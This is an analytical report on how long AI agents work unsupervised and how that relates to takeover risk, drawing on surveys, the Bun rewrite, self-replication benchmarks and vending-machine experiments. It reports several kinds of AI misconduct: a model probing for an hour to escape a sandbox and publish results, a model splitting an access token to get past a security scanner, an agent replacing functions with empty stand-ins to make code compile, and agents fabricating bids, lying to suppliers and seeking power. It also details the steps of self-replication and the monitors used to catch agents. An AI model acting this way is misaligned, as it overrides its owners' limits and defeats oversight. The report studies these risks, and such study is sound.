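Large companies are using more agents, without clear evidence so far of higher profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. Among respondents from companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling up its use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents credited AI with any gain in operating profit, about the same as the year before.

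The survey measures how widely companies use agents more than how long agents work unsupervised, but it offers some evidence about supervision. Tinkoff and colleagues identify 92 "high performers", respondents who call the value of AI significant and attribute at least 5% of operating profit to it. In most business functions, this group was more than three times as likely as other respondents to be scaling up agents. It was also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output, and to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions. The group is small and its answers are self-reported, but they don't suggest that companies drop human checks as they get more value from agents.

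Cost is another reason for buyers to check an agent's work. One respondent in five said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and high performers reported such limits on coding agents about three times as often as others. An agent that works for a month could run up a large bill before anyone learns that it misunderstood the job. Even a buyer who fully trusted the agent's honesty would probably want to see some results in the first week.

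### Developers as their own customers

AI developers probably have more use for long, independent runs than most of their customers do, because developers have plenty of difficult technical work and can retrain a model that does it badly. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that several AI companies are working towards systems that improve themselves with little or no human help.

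Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development is automated. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. At AL4, the AI "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It had not reached AL5 in any of the work measured.

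Anthropic rated its own work for the index, using internal records and its own models. METR (2026) had earlier criticised the company's use of a staff survey in a risk report because of the survey's sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Work records avoid some of these problems, but the company is still grading itself, so the exact figure of 26% deserves some caution. The direction is more believable, because slightly generous grading could not turn 1% into 26%.

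Supervision at this scale is largely automatic. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitoring system checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions in the month, that comes to at least 21,000 blocks. A second system looked for problems afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passed about 50 to people.

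The staff who started these agents may also have read some of their work, but nobody could follow 30,000 agents step by step. Anthropic is therefore already paying for long stretches of work that no person watches in full, and for the monitors that can stop that work.

Developers have an incentive to reduce human involvement further. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than people can check it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic believes it is heading towards a future in which people still choose the direction but a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would then direct the equivalent of at least 100 workers and would have little time for each.

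OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*. Research projects often take months. OpenAI could divide them into short tasks with a person checking each one, but the more often people have to step in, the less automated the researcher would be.

### Eleven days of work on Bun

One large software project shows what a developer can get from a long AI job. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that the move would take a small team of engineers a full year. He did it in 11 days using a pre-release Claude model.

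Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had an interest in the model's success. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the result works. He found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new version in the Claude Code program, which suggests that Anthropic had put that version into everyday use.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Sumner set up about 50 workflows, each repeating a short cycle. In a typical cycle, one copy wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The agents saved 960 sets of changes between midnight and 6 a.m. on 6 May. Bun's existing test suite, with about a million checks, didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so the agents could use it to test whether the new version behaved like the old one.

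Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, tried it on three files first, and then monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days. Some of his corrections were essential. About two minutes into the main run, agents working in the same folder began to interfere with one another's changes, so he changed the workflow to block the commands responsible. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He stopped this by changing the instructions for the reviewing agents.

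The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how the agents translated the whole codebase over about two days while Sumner waited. That was the nearest the project came to long unsupervised work, and even then agents reviewed each other's changes. No single agent had to keep track of an 11-day plan, because the plan was in written guides and the workflows.

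The Bun port therefore shows demand for week-long projects more clearly than demand for week-long autonomy. Anthropic got 11 days of nearly continuous work from agents, with an engineer available to correct them. If short tasks and good tests are enough to complete such projects, some customers may never need an agent that can work alone for a week. This fits Drexler's picture of bounded services quite well, although the same general model did all the jobs.

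The project also shows why usage logs can be a poor guide to future demand. Sumner had earlier ruled out a rewrite because his users could not wait a year for other improvements, and when he tried it with Claude, he didn't at first expect it to work. A log of his earlier purchases would have shown no demand for an 11-day rewrite, since nobody was offering one that worked. The lack of month-long runs in today's logs may likewise mean that customers don't want them, or that today's agents would get little useful work done in a month.

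### The penalty for exceeding instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal, general-purpose model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. This is direct evidence that at least one developer puts training effort into long autonomy. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but during limited use inside the company it did things its users had not allowed, and OpenAI paused access.

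In one case, the model was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those. It was blocked by a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

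The result was also good. Other contestants saw it before OpenAI withdrew it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The model broke the rules through an hour of persistence much like the persistence OpenAI wanted from it in mathematics.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password for software. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so that the scanner would not recognise it. This showed some skill at evading a control, but the model explained what it was doing in its comments to the user, so it wasn't hiding its intentions from the person in charge.

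OpenAI responded by building new tests from the incidents, training the model to remember instructions over long runs, and adding a monitor that looks at the whole course of the work and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and has since been adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

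Releases meant for customers have faced the same pressure. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had also slowed its training a month earlier, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes OpenAI as saying that it paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and used the time to strengthen its safeguards.

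These commercial costs give OpenAI a strong reason to make its agents stay within limits, but much less reason to make them work for shorter periods. OpenAI kept the long-running model's ability to work for long stretches and tried to change what the model did with it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model became worse at finding weaknesses in a sandbox. If the changes worked as intended, the model was less likely to look for weaknesses, and the monitor was more likely to detect it if it did.

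### What supervised and unauthorised autonomy have in common

Buyers want an agent that works for a long time, keeps logs and has an owner who can stop it. They don't want one that keeps working against its owner's wishes. Both kinds of agent need many of the same skills.

| Skill | Use in work for an owner | Use against an owner's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering goals and constraints | Following the original instructions after days of work | Keeping to a plan across many separate steps |
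| Recovering from failure | Repairing software that no longer runs | Restoring a copy after someone deletes it |
| Dividing work among copies | Translating a large program in parallel | Running an operation from several machines |
| Persisting against obstacles | Trying new approaches to a hard proof | Looking for a way out of a sandbox |
| Reviewing its own work | Finding faults before the customer does | Finding mistakes that would expose the operation |

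The overlap is only partial, because agents at work depend on people more than their running times suggest. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 12% of stops were to ask for missing passwords or other access, and 11% were to get approval. When users interrupted Claude Code, 32% of the interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. An agent working against its owner would have none of this help, so a 45-minute run with an owner available doesn't show that Claude Code could work that long without one.

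Commercial demand could shrink this difference. Each stop takes up a customer's time, and a developer whose staff can't keep up with reviewing has good reason to train agents that need less help. Developers don't want to remove every stop, and Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. But an agent that can solve more problems without asking is more useful to its owner, and would also be better able to operate without an owner.

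Even training meant to keep agents under control can add to these skills. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember made the long-running model follow its instructions for longer. A model that remembers instructions better probably remembers plans better too, so the same training could make an agent less likely to act against its owner but more capable if it did.

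## Repeated tests of self-replication and resource acquisition

Researchers have tested self-replication more systematically than any other ability without an established market. An owner can switch off an agent that runs on one machine, but once the agent has put working copies of itself on other machines, the owner has to find every copy. Several groups have tested successive generations of models on replication or the steps leading up to it, and their results are the nearest thing to a time series for an ability that nobody buys. In nearly all of these tests, the researchers told the agent to replicate, so the results measure ability and give little indication of whether an agent would replicate without being told to.

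### The parts of replication

The most detailed test is the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025). *RepliBench* breaks down what an agent would need to do to spread across the internet without help into abilities small enough to test, with 20 families of tasks in four domains. The agents worked in a sealed-off environment, often with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors.

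| Domain | What the agent has to achieve | First results |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get money or computing power for new copies | Strong at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency; some success at persuading simulated people to give money; complete failure at identity checks |
| Obtaining model weights | Take a copy of the weights out of a protected system | Succeeded against simple security; struggled against more realistic defences |
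| Copying onto new machines | Set up a running copy that can make further copies | Could write programs that spread by themselves, but weak overall |
| Persisting there | Keep access for long periods without coming back under human control | Struggled to set up robust, lasting copies |

*RepliBench*, the accompanying paper by Black, Stickland and colleagues, lists 86 individual tasks and five models. The Institute's announcement lists seven models, with 65 tasks in one place and 86 in another.

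The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when Black and colleagues used only the hardest variants. The scoring was generous, because a model got credit for a task if any one of ten attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will pass such a test about half the time (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). This scoring is reasonable for renting a server, where a failed attempt does little harm, but less suitable for stealing weights, where the first failure might alert the people guarding them.

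A model that passes a test of every part of self-replication may still be unable to put the parts together. The AI Security Institute therefore claims only that a model that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate without help. Black and colleagues expected that the ability could soon emerge if models improved where they were weak or had human assistance.

Some of the failures had little to do with ability. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, or noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on. Others skipped steps that seemed ethically questionable. The scores may therefore understate what the models could do, and a later model could score higher only because it objected less.

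### Two years of rising scores

In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute compared older and newer models on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. These figures are averages over repeated attempts, so they are stricter than a score that requires only one success in ten attempts. The average for all 20 evaluations could be different.

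Skills that customers pay for improved over much the same period. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of the Institute's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months.

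The models may have become better at replication as a by-product of other training, but direct training in replication would produce the same pattern. Direct training seems less likely, because developers had little commercial reason to do it and some reason to avoid it. These figures also don't show which ability improved fastest, because success rates depend on task difficulty, and nobody has matched the difficulty of the replication tasks to that of the software tasks.

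Replication may also require hacking into a network, which companies pay security testers to do. The AI Security Institute measured this with a simulated network in which an attacker has to reach nine goals. It published results for the first three, each tested separately. Models increasingly reached the easiest of the three, but success rates on the other two remained low. So at about the time the best models passed 60% on simplified parts of replication, they were still poor at realistic network attacks, even though hacking, unlike replication, has a market.

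Errors also compound over a chain of steps, so a 60% success rate on separate parts implies a much lower rate for the whole process. The Institute therefore thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions. It had no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously.

### Persistence and identity checks

Although the average rose, models did much better at some stages than at others. When the AI Security Institute compared the five best models in the third quarter of 2025, they did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep access afterwards. The first RepliBench results had shown the same pattern.

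Some of the persistence tests are ordinary engineering, so they only partly support the conclusion that paid work teaches agents to rent servers but not to survive on them. In one, the agent has to build a system for controlling a network of machines according to a fixed specification, and a company that runs many servers needs something similar. A low score on such a task may only mean that the engineering was too hard for models in 2025, in which case better programming skill would raise it.

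A high score on that test would not settle the more important question of whether an agent can evade people who change their methods to find it, because nobody in the test does so. A later sign of progress comes from a real attack in July 2026. Scientific American quotes Hugging Face's account of the intrusion, in which the attackers' control system moved itself around.

Identity checks are another obstacle, because banks and other financial firms have to confirm who their customers are and an AI has no legal identity. In the first RepliBench tests, every model failed a simple simulated identity check. The AI Security Institute concluded that models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system without human help.

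The *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists passing identity checks among the abilities that RepliBench covers, but it gives no separate score for them. The strong results for obtaining money and computing power therefore don't show that models had learned to pass these checks. The Institute had expected models to get substantially better at passing them, because better image generators came out after it ran the first tests. If they did improve for that reason, a product that people buy to make pictures would have provided an ability that models lacked for self-replication.

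An agent that fails identity checks might still get money through a human accomplice or by using cryptocurrency, which the models tested in RepliBench could already handle.

### Tests of the whole process

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested self-replication from start to finish in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They told 32 AI systems to copy themselves onto a second machine and gave each ten attempts. Eleven succeeded at least once, and the two best succeeded seven times each. One model that succeeded three times had only about 14 billion parameters, so it could run on a mid-range personal computer.

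These results differed greatly from those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models on parts of the process and judged the risk to be minimal. Pan and colleagues argue that the companies' tests did not show everything the models could do. But the Fudan team made some parts easy by supplying the login details for the second machine and including start-up scripts in the files that each system had to copy. The agents still had to work out a plan and install software that the team had deliberately left off the list of requirements.

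One comparison in this study suggests that the ability to replicate can improve as a by-product of other training. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 models came out less than five months apart, and both have versions with about 70 billion parameters. On average, the newer one got 32% further through the stages of replication, and it needed 18% fewer steps when it succeeded. Since the two are about the same size, the likely cause is better training, and Meta had no obvious reason to train a model to replicate. This is a single pair of models, but success across all 32 systems also correlated with general ability and with coding.

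In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran successive Claude and GPT models through the same test. To succeed, the agent had to break into a second machine without being given login details, install a model there and get it answering requests.

The headline result rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out nine months later. The figures for each stage show where the improvement happened.

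| Model and release date | Took full control of the machine | Copied the weights | Started the model | Had a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
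| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |

These percentages exclude attempts in which the model refused. Most rows are based on fewer than 50 attempts, so the exact values are uncertain. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts (95% confidence interval about 65% to 90%), and Opus 4 succeeded in two of 36 (about 2% to 18%). The difference between them is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

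The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the Palisade researchers think the jump closely tracks improvements in hacking and coding. The stage figures support the link to coding, or more exactly to technical work such as moving large files and getting software to run. They give much less support to the link to hacking, because even the oldest models in the table almost always broke in, so better hacking could hardly have raised their scores.

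Hacking mattered more for small models. Air and colleagues also tested two of Alibaba's Qwen models with the same number of parameters. The older one took control of the machine in 36% of attempts and never produced a working copy. The newer one took control in 81% and produced a working copy in 13%, so it was better at both the break-in and the later stages.

Air and colleagues warn that when one agent handed the copying over to another, the later failures usually came from running out of working memory or from file transfers timing out, and they don't count these as limits of ability. That distinction matters less for whether self-replication improves as a by-product of training for paid work. Agents also need to manage limited memory and keep track of slow jobs to do paid work reliably, so training for reliability could remove these failures too.

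GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 10%. If refusals count as failures, the success rates fall to 15% and 72%. Those lower rates are a better guide to what happens when somebody asks these models to replicate, but the rates that exclude refusals better reflect what the models could do if they were willing.

The Claude and GPT models each copied a Qwen model that was already on their machine, rather than themselves, because their developers keep their weights private. The 81% figure therefore does not cover stealing well-guarded weights, which RepliBench had found difficult. The Qwen models did copy their own weights. The best of them succeeded 33% of the time, the same rate as GPT-5.4, and ran on a single specialised processor.

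Air and colleagues then let this model continue by itself. Given one instruction, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next machine. They published this as a demonstration and gave no success rate for the whole chain. In their laboratory version, which used a larger Qwen model and a different weakness at each step, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

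### What the easy conditions leave out

Security specialists accepted that the Palisade result was new but doubted that it would carry over to real networks. The researchers had planted one easily exploited weakness in each machine and installed no defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity expert quoted by Futurism, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even a medium level of monitoring might make the outcome far less scary.

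This objection applies mainly to breaking in, which contributed little to the rise among the Claude and GPT models. Stronger defences would have lowered every model's success rate, perhaps to zero for some. But a model that has learned to copy and start another model could still use that skill on any machine it gained access to by other means, including one it rented.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* adds that the researchers told the models to replicate and pointed them at the vulnerable machines. The instruction doesn't make the test weaker evidence of ability, since an agent that fails when told to do something would probably also fail if it tried unprompted.

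A more serious limitation is that the agent was told which machines to target. Outside the laboratory, it would have to find machines that are both poorly defended and powerful enough to run it. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle, but they didn't test it. Palisade's public simulator produces 13,000 copies of a model within twelve hours because it assumes an unlimited supply of such machines. The Decoder reports that the researchers present this figure as an upper limit.

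Copying a large model is also conspicuous. The biggest Qwen model in the study is about 119 gigabytes, and O'Reilly thought that sending that much data through a company's network after every break-in would be very easy to notice. Air and colleagues reply that AI companies routinely move files of this size, and that organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, while the study's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy. This reply is persuasive for a data centre full of AI models but weaker for an ordinary company, because the ten-day figure covers intrusions in general, and most intruders don't need to move 100 gigabytes.

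Nobody in the study tried to remove the copies. An attempt counted as a success once the new model responded, even if a technician would have deleted it the next morning. The 81% success rate covers only getting onto a machine and starting up. The study has no figure for how long the copies could remain there.

### Smaller models on cheaper machines

Some of these obstacles depend on the size of the model. In the newest study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examine replication with smaller models on cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested.

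Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach the same level by the end of 2026, with small replicators possible soon after. This forecast also depends on the simplified tests being a fair guide to real devices.

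A replicator of this kind would spread slowly, taking days to double its number of copies, but it would not need to find rare and expensive servers. Its smaller weights would be less conspicuous to move, and there would be no central point at which to shut it down. However, a model that fits on a television box would be much less capable than the best models of its time, so it might survive without being able to do much damage.

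An agent running on GLM-5.2 can also skip one part of the original list, stealing its own weights, because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another open model performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Better defences around private weights would therefore do little to prevent replication by models only slightly behind the best.

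### Which parts improved with paid skills

The parts of replication that improved most are close to work that AI developers need done. Every developer has to move models between machines, start them and check that they respond. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks alone. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

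That last task is harder than installing existing serving software, which was enough in Palisade's test, so the 25% doesn't conflict with the 81% for Opus 4.6. But OpenAI clearly wants agents that are good at running models and has a reason to train them for it, so much of the rise in replication scores may come directly from commercial demand.

The same explanation fits both renting servers and breaking into weakly defended machines. Models' ability to combine many steps lagged at first and then improved quickly, at least in Palisade's test, as one would expect from reliability training.

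Agents lagged on persistence in both sets of results from the AI Security Institute, and in the first set they were also weak at taking weights from a well-defended system. They failed identity checks completely in early 2025, and there is no later score. Taking weights and passing identity checks both involve an opponent, such as a security team guarding the weights or a bank verifying a customer's identity. Apart from security testing, paid work gives agents less practice against opponents. But the tests don't show that this caused the weak results, because the same tasks were often also harder engineering.

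In the toy model, the carry-over share for copying and starting a model seems high, perhaps close to 1. None of these tests gives a good estimate of the share for staying in operation while competent people try to remove the agent. Developers may also have less reason to measure this than before. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI has moved self-replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release, and that Anthropic's 2026 policy drops autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger one of its higher levels of safeguards.

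## Experiments in running for weeks without supervision

The copies in Palisade's replication test only had to start up. To contribute to a takeover, a copy would have to keep working for weeks or months with nobody to correct it. Several groups have tested how well agents do this by putting them in charge of shops, radio stations and simulated towns. These agents dealt with customers and colleagues, and nobody was trying to shut them down, so the experiments mostly show how long agents last without opposition.

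### A simulated vending machine

The longest series of results comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. *Vending-Bench*, a 2025 paper by its founders, Backlund and Petersson, gave agents a simulated vending machine to manage. An agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and tell a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to restock the machine. Each job is simple, but a run can last more than 200 simulated days, and the agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, though it can keep notes on the rest.

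A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the same job for five hours.

| Who ran the machine | Average final worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 67 (still selling at the end) |
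| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with more than twice as much as the person, counting both cash and unsold stock, but in one run it sold nothing. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they tried, though a single attempt can't confirm that. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more cash than it started with.

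### How long runs go wrong

Most of the failures in Vending-Bench began with a small mistake about a delivery. A supplier would give an arrival date, and the agent would assume on the morning of that date that the goods had come. When it tried to restock, it got an error. A person would probably have waited until the afternoon, but the agents often treated the error as a crisis. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then, when it kept being charged a $2 fee, tried to report the fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly believed that a supplier had kept its money, and sent daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In one run, o3-mini started typing out what it would do instead of using its tools, and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages.

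The agents seem to have had more trouble noticing that a belief was false than storing enough information. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation between when an agent's memory filled up and when it stopped selling (0.167 across nine models). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

Agents also invented facts, and in one experiment this affected real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. On 31 March it made up a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, and the next day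 it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer.

Claudius recovered from this after inventing a meeting with Anthropic's security team. Its notes say it learned at the meeting that someone had altered it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It then went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how Claudius came out of it, so it is hard to count the recovery as a skill.

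Claudius lost money mainly by undercharging. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to anyone who argued for them, and gave some goods away. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sold online for $15. In a later trial in a newspaper's offices, according to Futurism, the agent began with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

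Some agents drifted away from their goal without making any particular mistake. Andon Labs gave four models a radio station each and $20 to start with, according to Radio Online's *AI-Run Radio Experiment Reveals Distinct Personalities*. The instructions were identical, but the broadcasts soon differed widely. Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station* reports that Gemini became fixated on pairing tragedies with pop songs and that Claude tried to quit over concerns about burnout. Each model ran only one station, so nobody can tell which of these habits are typical of the model rather than chance results of a single run.

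The same problem affects Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the most elaborate of these experiments. The company set up five simulated towns of ten agents each and planned to run them for 15 days. The agents had professions, memories, a currency, more than 120 tools and a constitution they could amend. Only the underlying model differed between towns. NDTV's *What Happens When AI Runs Society?* reports that Claude's town was stable and free of crime, while the agents in Grok's committed 183 crimes and died out within four days.

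Emergence AI argues that this kind of drift appears only over long periods, and that short tests of well-defined tasks will miss it. That seems right, but one run per model is weak evidence about any particular model, because the ten agents react to each other and a single early crime could change the whole run. The models were also unevenly matched. A directory entry for *Emergence World* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 alongside Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, which are their developers' faster and cheaper models. And a town's collapse may reflect its agents' inclination to violence more than an inability to plan. The experiment does show that a group of agents can fail within days without any outside enemy.

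### Whether newer models last longer

Project Vend's shop started to do better as Anthropic moved it to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Weekly losses became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had not trained a model to run a shop, so the newer models' contribution was a by-product of other training. But Anthropic also gave Claudius better tools, including a customer database and a display of what each item had cost, and it credits much of the improvement to making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Because the models and tools changed together, it isn't possible to tell how much each contributed.

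Adding a second agent as a manager helped less. The manager, Seymour Cash, was supposed to stop Claudius from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic notes that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots.

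Andon Labs has since opened AI-run stores and cafes, which Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) traces back to the office shop. A simulation is more useful for comparing models, though, because every model faces the same task. Andon Labs' current simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, covers a simulated year and scores agents by the money they have at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that this version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.

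| Model | Average final balance over five runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that. The top agents in this table can evidently run the business for a long time without ruining it, and they may fall short of the human estimate mainly because of weaker commercial judgement rather than a lack of endurance.

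The balance doesn't rise with every new model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessors. Opus 5 then returned to about the level of Opus 4.7, with a lead much smaller than the margin of error.

One possible reason for the fall is that Opus 4.8 behaved better, and so may have given up profitable tricks. Andon Labs had seen Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview deceive others and seek power over them to make more money. It did not see this in Opus 4.8, although the model still joined some price cartels. Another possible reason is that Opus 4.8 was easier for others to cheat. A post on X that Backlist reproduces cites Anthropic's documentation for this, and describes poor resistance to hostile agents as one of the model's weaknesses.

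Later models again used dishonest business tactics. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a rival's lower price and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Opus 5 inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. An agent's final balance therefore reflects its honesty and resistance to fraud as well as its endurance. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents that run vending machines at several sites, similarly notes that it is hard to tell from final results alone why an agent succeeded.

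These scores are also imperfect evidence of by-product improvement. Backlund and Petersson chose a business partly because acquiring capital is necessary in many scenarios where AI becomes dangerous, and they warned that developers might advance this ability by training their models to do well on the test. Developers would have a commercial reason to do this, since customers seem to want agents that can be trusted with longer jobs. But the early failures, such as forgetting an order or panicking over a late delivery, would also spoil almost any long job, so developers could train agents to avoid them without trying to make them better at running vending machines.

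### Hours of work and hours alone

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how long a job an agent can do, and it is easily mistaken for a measure of how long an agent can run by itself. The estimates in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from over a hundred software tasks. METR times skilled people on each task and has each model try it several times. METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the model's predicted chance of success is one half.

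On this measure, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks because too few are long enough. The Mythos figure is therefore a lower limit, and nobody has a usable figure for the stronger models that followed. Nearly all the tasks involve software or research, and METR warns in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI abilities vary greatly between kinds of task.

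The 16 hours are how long a human expert would take, and the agent might finish the same task in two hours or in twenty, with or without supervision. The time that agents spend alone is a separate quantity. An agent with a horizon of 1,000 hours could still need a person to restart it every evening. Long runs also don't require a long horizon, since an agent with a horizon of 20 minutes could run a simple routine for a year. A run of the original Vending-Bench simulated months of business, but it took only five to ten hours of real time and consisted of jobs that a person could do in minutes. Project Vend's first phase lasted about a month, but people helped throughout.

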